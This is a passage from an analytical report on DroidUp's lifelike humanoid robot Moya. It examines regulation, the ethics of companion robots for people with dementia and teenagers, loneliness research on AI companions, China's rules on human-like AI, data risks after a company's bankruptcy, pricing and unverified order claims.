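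Loneliness is not a disease, so DroidUp's present claim does not appear to make Moya a medical device. "Assisting nursing" is vaguer and could make it one if it came to include clinical monitoring. In China, low-risk medical devices need only a filing with the regulator, but those in the two higher-risk classes need registration, supported by evidence that they are safe and effective. DroidUp does not appear to have announced a filing or registration for Moya.

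Paro's developers made medical claims for their robot seal. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* (2014) calls it a "neurological therapeutic medical device", and the United States regulates it as one. Doing the same for Moya would take time and money, and DroidUp would need much better trials than anyone has yet run on a lifelike robot. But if DroidUp avoids medical claims, a hospital has little reason to pay for Moya out of a treatment budget.

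### If a resident takes Moya for a person

The best-known objection to companion robots for older people comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), which argues that people benefit from such robots largely by deceiving themselves about what the robots are, and that it is wrong to design machines that encourage this. Most people who stroke a robot dog know that it isn't alive, but a person with dementia may not know that Moya is a robot, especially if it makes eye contact and its hand is warm.

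This could easily happen in a care home. The residents in Moyle's trial scored an average of about 7 out of 30 on a cognitive test, and most had impaired hearing, sight or another sense. The mistake could also be physically dangerous, because a resident who took Moya for a nurse might lean on it or wait for it to help them to the toilet.

Some researchers reply that deception can be justified. In *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), Andreas Matthias argued that it is permissible under certain conditions and sometimes even right. Care staff often act on a similar view. Ian James and colleagues reported in 2006 that nearly all the staff they surveyed had lied to people with dementia, usually to spare them distress. Someone who asks for a long-dead husband every afternoon may grieve again each time a carer says he is dead. By the same reasoning, a resident who enjoys talking to Moya gains nothing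 from being told repeatedly that it is a machine.

That is a good reason not to correct a resident constantly, but a weaker reason to build a robot that encourages the mistake. A carer can decide when to tell a comforting lie and stop if it causes harm, whereas Moya looks the same to everyone, all day.

The deception may also be unnecessary. *A Minimal Design of a Human Infant Presence* (Sumioka, Yamato and colleagues, 2021) describes giving older people with dementia HIRO, a baby-sized robot that has no facial features and plays a recording of a real infant's voice. People accepted it, and there was no significant difference between HIRO and a similar robot with a smiling face. The study was too limited to prove that faces don't matter, and people may still have imagined a baby. But if a faceless robot can comfort someone, DroidUp needs to show what a resident gains from one that could pass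 for a nurse.

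## What would it mean to sell Moya as a companion?

DroidUp wants to sell Moya as a companion to institutions, which would share the robot among older people or teenagers. It is not yet offering Moya to individuals as a friend or partner at home. Talking to an AI companion can make people feel less lonely for a while, but people who use one heavily over months tend to be lonelier. Researchers have only partly worked out why. China's new rules on human-like AI probably cover Moya when it keeps people company, but not when it works at a reception desk.

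### What DroidUp has promised

According to Thompson, Li Qingdu said that a robot serving people should be warm so that people can "connect with" it. The promotional article in ITBear科技资讯 goes further, describing Moya as moving from exhibit to "partner".

Two weeks after that article, Li was more guarded, telling Hu that emotional companionship looked commercially promising but carried many risks and controversies in China. 中国电子报 (2026), a Chinese electronics newspaper, quotes Li as saying that companionship for adults becomes troublesome once it raises ethical risks.

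The sales pitch and the caution are compatible if DroidUp distinguishes between comforting a care-home resident and supplying an adult with a romantic partner. The two uses will be hard to keep apart because the robot's face, skin and software would be the same. A care home can supervise how people use its robot, but DroidUp would have much less influence over a private owner.

In June 2026, DroidUp forecast that robots in general would really enter homes in two to three years, sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The company has not promised a household Moya by then.

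### Did DroidUp advertise a "robot girlfriend"?

In April 2026 eWeek reported that a "separate marketing narrative from DroidUp" described a customisable Moya as an AI "robot girlfriend", but the article doesn't quote or link to any such marketing.

The phrase had already appeared two months earlier in *Robot girlfriends are a reality as Chinese company creates $173,000 AI companion* (Fan, 2026), on Supercar Blondie, a website known mainly for expensive cars. Both articles mention silicone skin, human warmth, a choice of hairstyle and body shape, and movement about 90% like a person's. But "robot girlfriends" is the website's own description, and the only purpose Fan attributes to DroidUp is companionship, conversation and emotional interaction.

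eWeek's writer most likely read Fan's article, or another based on it, and mistook a journalist's phrase for the company's. Nobody seems to have found the phrase in an advertisement from DroidUp or a reseller, or in an earlier social media post. Such an advertisement or post may have existed and disappeared, but eWeek's report isn't good evidence of that.

The worry about sexualised design has grounds besides that phrase. DroidUp advertises a choice of sex and appearance, and the version it has shown most looks like a young woman. ITBear科技资讯 compares Moya to a real *shaonü*, a Chinese word for a teenage girl or young woman, and the same article recommends the robot for teenagers and elder care. Thompson expected people to sexualise Moya even though DroidUp hoped to see it in aged care.

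DroidUp does not appear to have advertised any sexual function, but a head teacher who searched for Moya online would quickly find the girlfriend headlines. A robot with a plainer face, or the planned male version, might be easier to sell to a school.

### Why people might want one

Some people clearly want artificial company. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) describes a survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social involvement with AI. Most of them presumably used a phone or a computer, which costs far less than a robot.

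The best evidence for AI companions comes from short experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that chatting with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, people who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after using it. The effect seemed to come largely from feeling heard.

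This supports DroidUp's idea of a patient listener. A robot doesn't get tired of a resident who tells the same story every afternoon, and it could be available at three in the morning, when a care home has few staff on duty. For someone who would otherwise have no one to talk to, an artificial listener may be much better than nothing.

The same patience could become a problem. 中国电子报 asks whether living with a robot that always obeys would make people less tolerant of real relationships. The question is more pressing because UBTECH is also promoting companion robots. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the promise that the robot will "love you unconditionally", which no friend or spouse can match.

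### What happens after the first week

Longer studies are less encouraging, but most of them can't show that AI companions cause loneliness. Lonely people may be more likely to use AI companions in the first place. A divorce or a move to a new city, for example, could also make a person both lonelier and more interested in a chatbot.

Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness led to this use or resulted from it.

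About 93% of the young people in the survey had at least one strong friendship in person, which gives little support to the idea that AI has already replaced their friends. Most users weren't very enthusiastic about their AI companions, and in most countries the most common rating for the relationship was medium. Almost half of Australian users rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

Gallup's most relevant finding for DroidUp's teenage listener is that young people with no friendships of any kind, online or in person, were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. The association held after the researchers controlled for country, age, gender and the quality of the relationship with parents. It is only an association, but it suggests that a school worried about isolated pupils should consider a mentor or counsellor before a robot.

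Studies that follow the same people over time give a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Moen's research summary on an app maker's website, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. Loneliness and chatbot use could therefore reinforce each other, but a lasting problem such as poor health could also produce this pattern.

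Only random assignment deals with that problem properly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. Voice initially seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

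People who used the chatbot most were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot, so this result is only a correlation. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made the average participant lonelier.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03). If that coefficient is in standard deviations, it would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16). The 14-day group also met more people in person and spent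 more time socialising.

This is the strongest evidence of a causal effect, but it isn't about companions. Of the participants, 84.4% used AI most often for productivity. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, and some may have expected to feel better.

The participants' explanation is still relevant to Moya. Many of them had asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to AI. A care-home resident who asks Moya what is for lunch doesn't ask a carer or the person in the next chair, and those small exchanges may make up much of the resident's social life. Moya would do more good if it brought residents together, for instance by starting a group game, than if it answered every question itself.

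### What a body might change

Nobody appears to have run a long trial comparing a lifelike robot with the same AI on a phone. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, argue in their commentary *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that a warm body and a face don't necessarily make people more attached. They say people often project feelings more easily onto a companion without a body because they can imagine it however they like, while a robot with visible faults leaves less room for imagination. They expect the risks to grow again as robots become more realistic, especially if a robot looks like a particular person.

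Moya's stiff walk and slightly misaligned eyes could well limit attachment, though this is an argument rather than a finding. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's comparison of robots with voice assistants also gives little reason to expect a body to have a large effect in either direction.

How much time people spend with Moya may matter more than its body. People can take a phone everywhere, but a care-home resident who shared Moya with 23 others might get only 45 minutes a week with it. That is near the bottom of the range in Fang's trial, where participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 35 minutes a week and heavy use was the main concern. Residents would have little chance to become dependent on Moya, but they also couldn't use it whenever they felt lonely.

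A Moya at home would reverse this. It could be available all day, battery permitting, and its owner could touch it, dress it and choose its face. It would also collect much more information about its owner than a chatbot does. Financial News reports that Moya navigates using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Together with the cameras behind its eyes, the lidar could map the home and record who visits.

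Financial News also quotes the technology journalist Kurt Knutsson, who warned of surveillance, emotional manipulation and unauthorised data collection, and argued that a guide robot doesn't need warm skin or facial expressions. The second point is fair for a receptionist but less persuasive for a companion, because people may want a pleasant face and touch from one. However, the intimacy DroidUp is selling would make any data Moya collects more sensitive.

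### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version, called the Interim Measures, with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The measures took effect on 15 July.

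The full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated, applies to AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public sustained emotional interaction, including care, company and support. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and education are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The result for DroidUp's four intended uses would probably be as follows.

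| Use | Would the rules apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| High-end reception | Probably not | Greeting visitors and answering questions is customer service |
| Elder care | Probably | Regular company meant to ease loneliness is sustained emotional interaction |
| Listener for teenagers | Probably | The education exemption doesn't cover continuing emotional support |
| Entertainment | Depends on the design | One meeting with a fan is brief, but a character could build a relationship over many meetings |

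It is not entirely clear whether the rules apply to robots. The December draft covered "products or services", while the final text covers only services, so a robot maker could argue that it sells a machine. That argument looks weak, because Moya's conversation would still be a service after the sale, and the final text's list of text, images, audio and video is open-ended. 段 and colleagues cite a lifelike elder-care robot as a product that no single set of rules fully covers, because it combines emotional interaction with physical risks. 中国电子报 also treats the rules as relevant to companion humanoids.

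It is less clear who would have to follow the rules. The duties fall on the "provider", which could mean the care home that uses Moya with residents, DroidUp, or the company that supplies DroidUp's language model. In a law journal article, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), 董慧娟 and 汪彬 criticise the rules for leaving the regulated party unclear and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Until regulators settle this, a care home would be wise to assign each duty in its contract with DroidUp.

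Providers' main duty is to avoid encouraging dependence. They must not flatter users so much that users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and they must not make replacing human contact a goal of the service. They must tell users that they are dealing with AI, remind them every two hours of continuous use to watch the time, and stop promptly when someone asks to end the conversation. The two-hour reminder could matter in a private flat, though it would not be triggered in a 15-minute session at a care home.

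Under the rules, providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other emotional services. Moya could act as a listener for teenagers, but might not be allowed to behave like an affectionate older sister. The service must also have a mode for minors that lets guardians receive safety alerts and see an overview of how the child uses the service.

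The rules partly determine whom Moya should alert if a pupil talks about self-harm. When a user's life is clearly in danger, the provider must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact. That could save a life, but it could also endanger a child whose guardian is abusing them. A school would need its own procedure for that case.

Protection for older users is lighter. Providers must guide them toward healthy use, display risks prominently and respond to requests for help. The draft would have banned services from imitating an older user's relatives, but the final text does not. These rules could therefore allow DroidUp to give Moya the face and voice of a resident's dead husband, though other laws on likeness and personal data would apply. The government explicitly encourages companionship for older people, so it is trying to shape this market rather than prevent it.

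A provider launching a human-like service must carry out a safety assessment, however few users the service has, and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. According to Latham & Watkins, an American law firm, separate measures from March 2026 require expert ethics review for some high-risk AI that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. 段 and colleagues think companion robots may be in that category. DroidUp does not appear to have announced a safety assessment or an ethics review for Moya.

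The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, a sixth of Moya's reported price. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which would be a much greater threat to a company with few products.

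### If the companion's maker fails

Private conversations can quickly become assets for sale, as the case of Character.AI shows. Former Google researchers founded the American company in 2021, and its chatbots play characters that users create. It had more than 20 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* explains that users often talked to the same character for weeks or months, and that the company stored every exchange on its servers.

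The company then proposed to auction those records with the rest of the business. According to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), the records included the chats of 2.1 million minors, and the only bidder then known had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

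Brown urged the court to change the terms of the auction, which was set for 1 December. Constantin also reports a complaint by the attorneys general that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data. Such a promise is less reliable once a company is bankrupt, because its creditors want it to sell whatever has value.

China's new rules might not prevent a similar sale. They forbid a provider to give users' conversations to a third party unless the users agree or another law allows it. The Personal Information Protection Law lets a bankrupt company transfer personal data if it tells people who will receive it. The recipient must keep to the original purpose or ask for consent again. The new rules also let users have their conversations deleted, but a resident with dementia may not know that any were stored.

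A robot's owner could lose the companion as well as the data. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. It warned that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who treated Moxie as a friend. Embodied later offered software that let owners run the robot without those servers, but installing it took some technical skill.

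DroidUp does not appear to have said whether Moya could hold a conversation without the company's servers. The Interim Measures require a provider to warn users before it ends a service, or to announce the closure promptly if it can't, but they don't require the provider to keep the robot working. A care home that wanted more protection would have to negotiate it before buying Moya, for example by asking for software that runs on the premises and a guarantee that DroidUp will delete residents' conversations if the company closes.

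## Who could justify paying 1.2 million yuan, and has anyone bought a Moya?

An entertainment company or a paid attraction could perhaps earn back the price of a Moya if people came especially to see it. A hotel or care home would almost certainly not save enough in wages to cover the price. DroidUp claims more than 1,000 orders, but it isn't clear how many are for Moya. As of 5 December 2026, neither the company nor any customer appears to have announced a delivery.

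### Eight times the "healthy" price

In September 2025, four months before the showing, Li Qingdu told Zhang that a healthy price for a humanoid was about 150,000 yuan, an eighth of what Moya costs.

Li was mainly arguing against prices that are too low. Li's model was the iPhone, whose price stays about the same from one version to the next and leaves enough profit to pay for new ideas. Li argued that a company that sells robots too cheaply can't guarantee their quality or repair them properly, and that its customers may find it has gone out of business. Li thought investors' money was probably pushing many robot makers into the price war, and didn't put most of the blame on the makers.

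Li also said that humanoids, like cars, would come in cheap, expensive and specialised models. Elon Musk's figure of $30,000 (about 210,000 yuan) applied only to general consumer robots. DroidUp could reasonably call Moya a specialised model.

But just before giving the 150,000 yuan figure, Li listed jobs that ordinary customers might want a humanoid to do, including elder care and greeting and guiding visitors. Those are close to two of the four uses DroidUp now proposes for Moya. If 150,000 yuan is a fair price for a robot that does those jobs, a buyer is paying roughly a million yuan more for one that looks human.

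### What might explain the price

DroidUp does not appear to have explained how it set Moya's price of 1.2 million yuan. The best clues to DroidUp's costs come from UBTECH, whose U1 companions are also lifelike. Yicai's *最高近百万元的“赛博伴侣”，谁会买单？* (2026) quotes UBTECH's founder, Zhou Jian, as saying that workers have had to implant every eyelash by hand. The company's engineers say a U1 head has 2,000 to 3,000 parts, 60–70% as many as an entire Walker S2, UBTECH's industrial humanoid.

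Silicone skin also makes the engineering harder. It stretches unevenly over the mechanism, so moving a motor twice as far doesn't move a cheek twice as far, and engineers have to correct for this. Two heads built to the same design may smile differently. Zhou Di, an engineer on the science ministry's list of experts, told Yicai that makers also struggle to produce skin without defects and to keep expressions consistent.

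DroidUp probably faces similar problems and has to spread the cost of solving them over fewer robots. For example, if it had spent 30 million yuan developing the face, skin and software, it would need to recover 300,000 yuan from each of 100 Moyas, but only 30,000 from each of 1,000. A custom face would add the cost of sculpting it, making a mould and adjusting the expressions.

These costs probably don't account for the whole price, because UBTECH sells one full-size lifelike model for 169,800 yuan. DroidUp may be charging what it thinks a few wealthy customers will pay, which is a normal way to introduce an expensive product. By Li's reasoning, a good profit on each robot should help fund repairs, though DroidUp would still have to sell enough robots to stay in business.

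### The cost of an hour

If a Moya lasted five years and worked six hours a day, 300 days a year, its price would come to 240,000 yuan a year for 1,800 hours of work, or about 133 yuan an hour. This excludes repairs, software, electricity and the staff who look after the robot.

Shanghai's official average wage for 2024 was about 12,400 yuan a month. Employer contributions to social insurance and housing funds add roughly a third to that, so an average employee working 1,984 hours a year costs about 100 yuan an hour. Receptionists and care workers usually earn less than the average. At an assumed wage of 8,000 yuan a month, one would cost about 65 yuan an hour, or half as much as Moya.

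The five years and the six hours are both guesses. DroidUp does not appear to have published a working life or a warranty period. Zhou Di doubts that lifelike robots will be durable, partly because machines with so many moving joints may break down often. The table shows how much the answer depends on these guesses.

| Working life | Use | Total hours | Price per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 6 hours a day, 300 days a year | 14,400 | 83 yuan |
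| 5 years | 6 hours a day, 300 days a year | 9,000 | 133 yuan |
| 3 years | 6 hours a day, 300 days a year | 5,400 | 222 yuan |
| 5 years | 3 hours a day, 300 days a year | 4,500 | 267 yuan |
| 3 years | 3 hours a day, 300 days a year | 2,700 | 444 yuan |
| 5 years | 12 hours a day, 360 days a year | 21,600 | 56 yuan |

Moya would cost less than the assumed receptionist only in the last case, which would require it to work twelve hours a day, almost every day, for five years.

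The battery may not allow even six hours. Walker III, which reportedly shares its chassis with Moya, runs for six hours on a charge, according to Zhang, but Moya also has to power its face and heat its skin. A robot maker interviewed for *你会买个“赛博伴侣”回家吗* (谢丹颖, 2026) put the battery life of UBTECH's U1 at two to four hours. If Moya were similar and took two hours to recharge, it could work five to seven hours of a nine-hour day. A receptionist robot could stay plugged in at the desk, but not while walking anyone to a lift.

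Heat could also shorten the robot's working day. Li told 胡 that silicone and clothing make it hard for a lifelike robot to shed the heat from its machinery. That could force the robot to pause even when it has plenty of charge.

Upkeep makes the comparison worse for Moya. If repairs, spare parts and software cost 10% of the purchase price each year, they would add 67 yuan an hour to the 133, for a total of 200. An employee who spent an hour a day cleaning and checking the robot would add about 11 more. Buyers would also need to know whether the software requires a subscription. Zhou Jian expects UBTECH to earn money from continuing fees as well as sales, and DroidUp could do the same.

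The calculation so far assumes that an hour of Moya's work replaces an hour of a person's. It probably wouldn't, because staff would have to stay nearby to take over when the robot couldn't help. If Moya did half of a receptionist's work for 9,000 hours, it would save about 290,000 yuan. A buyer who also had to pay 10% of the purchase price each year for upkeep would then break even at a price of about 190,000 yuan, which is close to the price that Li called healthy.

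A care home faces much the same problem. If 24 residents shared one Moya for 30 hours a week, the purchase alone would cost 240,000 yuan a year, or 10,000 per resident. Employing a person for the same hours at the assumed wage would cost about 100,000 yuan a year, and that person could also fetch a blanket or notice that somebody looked ill. To justify buying Moya, the home would need good evidence that residents got something from it that they wouldn't get from a human visitor, or it would have to be unable to find a visitor.

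Li expects buyers not to apply this kind of arithmetic to companionship. That may be true of a family buying for a lonely parent, but DroidUp is selling to businesses first, and a manager who asks for 1.2 million yuan will usually have to justify the expense.

### When a crowd could pay for it

Moya looks like a better investment for bringing in money than for saving wages. If annual upkeep is 10% of the purchase price, it would cost 360,000 yuan a year over five years. A theme park that earned 60 yuan from each additional visitor would cover this if Moya attracted 6,000 people a year who would not have come otherwise, or 20 a day for 300 days.

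Twenty extra visitors a day seems achievable for a busy attraction, but only if interest in Moya lasts. If the extra visitors stopped coming after the first year, the park would need about 22,000 of them in that year to recover the price and one year's upkeep. Zhou Di warned that robots that only converse are likely to sit idle once the novelty fades, and called them more like "advanced toys" than productive machines. Most public museums in China don't charge for general admission, so a museum would probably have to treat Moya as a publicity or education expense.

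Touring would help with the novelty problem, because it would keep bringing the robot to people who hadn't seen it before. If a game company had Moya made as one of its characters and took it to 30 fan events a year for two years, the price and upkeep would come to 1.44 million yuan, or 24,000 per event. Four hundred fans paying an extra 60 yuan each would cover that, but not the transport, the technicians or any fee for using the character. Moya's low weight would help, since two people could lift it into a van.

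Entertainment therefore has the strongest financial case of DroidUp's four uses. A fan who has come to meet a particular character cares what the robot looks like, so a plain humanoid wouldn't be an adequate substitute. The company also needs the robot to perform for only a few hours at a time, with its own staff present.

The price is harder to justify for high-end reception. A car dealer who made 10,000 yuan on each sale would need Moya to generate about 36 extra sales a year, and might attract as many people to the showroom with a much cheaper robot. According to Yicai, some small, agile humanoids now cost less than 30,000 yuan. A luxury hotel might buy Moya as advertising if it would be the first in its city with a lifelike receptionist, but the second hotel to buy one would get less attention.

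### Ways to avoid buying one outright

Renting suits a customer who wants a robot for a product launch or a holiday weekend. The largest Chinese rental experiment is Botshare, a platform that AgiBot and other robotics companies launched on 22 December 2025. Owners and local service firms supply the robots, and customers pay for the time or work they need. Shanghai Municipal Government's *World's first robot leasing platform secures seed funding* (2026) reports that Botshare attracted more than 200,000 registered users and over 200 orders a day in its first three weeks.

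Those figures amount to roughly 4,000 orders, or one for every 50 registered users, so most users probably signed up out of curiosity. There still seems to be real demand for short hires. Botshare expected shops, tourism and commercial events to be among the first to use rented robots widely, and these overlap with the places where Moya makes most sense.

Owners can charge very high rents while a robot is scarce. After Unitree's humanoids danced in China's televised New Year gala in early 2025, Chinese media reported rents of around 10,000 yuan a day for the company's small G1, which cost 99,000 yuan to buy. At that rate, an owner could have recovered the price in about ten days. Rents fell as more robots reached the market, and a Moya's owner would need high rents to last much longer to recover 1.2 million yuan.

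DroidUp does not appear to have announced a rental price for Moya. A rental company that hired one out for 100 days a year over three years would have to charge at least 5,200 yuan a day, made up of 4,000 to recover the purchase price and 1,200 for upkeep. Transport, a technician and profit would add to that. At 5,200 yuan a day, a customer who wanted the robot for fewer than about 70 days a year would spend less by renting than by buying one and keeping it for five years.

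A two-week trial at that rate would cost about 73,000 yuan, or 6% of the purchase price. This would be a sensible first step for most hotels and care homes, because they could count how many people used the robot and how often staff had to intervene. They would learn less about whether it would still be popular after six months.

DroidUp also sells customised projects and joint development, according to ITBear科技资讯, and these could divide the cost differently. DroidUp does not appear to have published terms for either, so the examples here are hypothetical. In a customised project, the customer might pay for a face, a script and connections to its own booking system as well as the robot. In joint development, a game company could contribute a character and some of the money, and DroidUp could contribute engineering in return for part of the income.

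A robot customised with the face of one company's mascot would be hard to sell second-hand. A contract that let the customer replace the head would reduce the buyer's loss. DroidUp has advertised interchangeable heads, but the price of a spare is unknown.

### More than 1,000 orders

DroidUp's claims about sales sounded stronger as 2026 went on, but they did not become much more specific.

| Date | Claim | What is missing |
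|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | More than 1,000 "intended orders" across DroidUp's products | Signed contracts, deposits, and the number for Moya |
| June 2026 | Moya is ready for mass production, has orders from leading customers and is already in use | Customers' names, quantities and places |
| July 2026 | More than 1,000 robots on order | Whether all are Moyas, and whether anyone has paid |

An intended order is a customer's statement that it means to buy. Customers can usually withdraw one at no cost, so it is better evidence of interest than of future income. When Gasgoo reported the February figure, DroidUp's products included Xueba 01 and Walker III as well as Moya, and Gasgoo didn't break down the orders by product.

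In June, the promotional article in ITBear科技资讯 credited Moya with "orders and recognition" from several leading companies. "Recognition" could mean only praise. The claim that Moya could go into mass production could be true even if no factory has built any yet.

Li's statement in July is the strongest of these claims. 胡's phrase, 在手订单, means "orders in hand" and normally describes orders that a company has accepted but not yet fulfilled. If that is what it means here, DroidUp had turned intentions into firm orders within five months. Li may also have been using the phrase loosely, since the total was "more than 1,000" on both occasions. 胡 reported the total immediately after describing Moya's intended uses, so it sounds like a figure for Moya, but Li may have been speaking about the whole company.

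The price is a reason to doubt that all the orders were for Moya. A thousand Moyas at 1.2 million yuan each would cost 1.2 billion yuan, about six times all the investment DroidUp appears to have disclosed. A start-up with signed contracts on that scale would have strong reason to publicise them and could probably raise money easily. More likely, many of the orders were for cheaper robots, were not binding, or came with large discounts.

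A deposit doesn't guarantee a sale. Customers paid 3,000 yuan to reserve UBTECH's U1 before they knew its full price. After seeing the price, one of them, a 40-year-old fan of romance games in Hangzhou, told 谢丹颖 that they needed to think more about the decision. DroidUp does not appear to have said that its customers have paid even a deposit.

Other companies have given better evidence of sales. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in May that the carmaker Chery had contracts for 1,030 police robots and had delivered 110, and it named some of the places where they were working. The figures come from the seller, but a journalist could check the named locations, such as a school in Wuhu.

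### The production forecast and the missing deliveries

In September 2025, before DroidUp showed Moya, Li told Zhang that the company expected to build several hundred robots that year and about 2,000 to 5,000 in 2026. Li was answering a question about Walker II and Walker III, so the forecast was not for Moya.

Building 2,000 robots in a year means finishing about 167 a month. That is plausible for a plain humanoid with standard parts. AgiBot had produced 15,000 humanoids by June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). That pace would be much harder for a robot with a handmade face. DroidUp would also have needed more customers. If it had exactly 1,000 orders in July and delivered them all by December, it would reach only half of the lower forecast.

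DroidUp does not appear to have published its actual output for 2025 or 2026. The forecast may have been too optimistic, or the company may have built many Walkers without attracting much attention. Neither would be strong evidence about demand for a lifelike robot that costs eight times as much.

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a delivered Moya, a named buyer or a signed contract. DroidUp also doesn't appear to have announced a new price. eWeek still gave a price of about $170,000 in April, and the reseller MVSHOP gave a similar one in August. The planned sale date was only "late 2026", so DroidUp is not yet clearly late.

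Somebody may have bought a Moya quietly. Private companies don't have to announce what they buy, and the June article claimed that Moya was already at work. A sale to a public hospital, school or museum would be easier to find, because such institutions in China generally publish notices of large purchases. The notice would also show what the buyer paid.

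## How do DroidUp's plans compare with those of other Chinese humanoid makers?

DroidUp's decision to keep Moya out of factories is fairly ordinary, since most humanoids sold by Chinese companies go to shows, laboratories, schools and public venues. Giving the robot a human face and skin is less common, but UBTECH, a much larger company, launched a lifelike range five months after DroidUp unveiled Moya. UBTECH's cheapest full-body model costs about a seventh as much as Moya and apparently can't walk. The model that probably can walk costs at least 880,000 yuan, so Moya's price is less unusual than it first looks.

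### A growing market with two big sellers

Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, with most of the growth coming from public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Its count for the first half was just over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (Counterpoint Research, 2026).

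The exact number of humanoid robots shipped is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the same six months: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 25,000 and put China's share at 77.9%, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) puts that share above 97%. The firms probably define humanoids differently, since some robots have wheels and others are closer to toys. But every count shows rapid growth, and Counterpoint and IDC both rank AgiBot first.

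*Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) gives Counterpoint's estimates of each maker's share of global humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 robots (43%) and Unitree more than 7,000 (31%). Galbot had about 5%, UBTECH 4.4% and Leju 2.9%. All other makers worldwide shipped about 14%, or roughly 3,100 robots. Xinhua counts more than 140 humanoid makers in China alone, so the smaller ones shipped at most about 23 robots each, on average, in those six months. DroidUp's claim of more than 1,000 orders looks very large by comparison.

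The leading makers are also becoming profitable. On 19 August 2026, Unitree became the first humanoid maker to list on a mainland Chinese stock exchange. Its shares opened at 1,100 yuan, a 629% premium, then fell considerably. The company earned a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.82 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Tian Lihui, a finance professor quoted by Xinhua, expects investors to judge the industry by its profits from now on. DroidUp still depends on private investors, who can now compare it with a profitable company.

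Unitree and AgiBot make their money from much cheaper robots than Moya. AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or about 206,000 yuan for each humanoid it shipped. Unitree's revenue per humanoid was about 164,000 yuan. Both companies also sell other things, so the average humanoid probably sold for less than these figures.

### Is it unusual to avoid factories?

IDC (2026) reports that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of humanoid deployments in 2025. In data collection, robots practise tasks, often with a person steering them, to produce training material for AI. Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026 are similar, with shows, data collection and research making up more than 60% of shipments and guiding and shop work another 19%. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, so more than four in five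 humanoids went to other uses.

By contrast, *UBTech’s UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* (Cheng, 2026) cites IDC for the claim that over 90% of humanoids were in industrial settings. This is probably a mistake, because IDC's account contradicts it.

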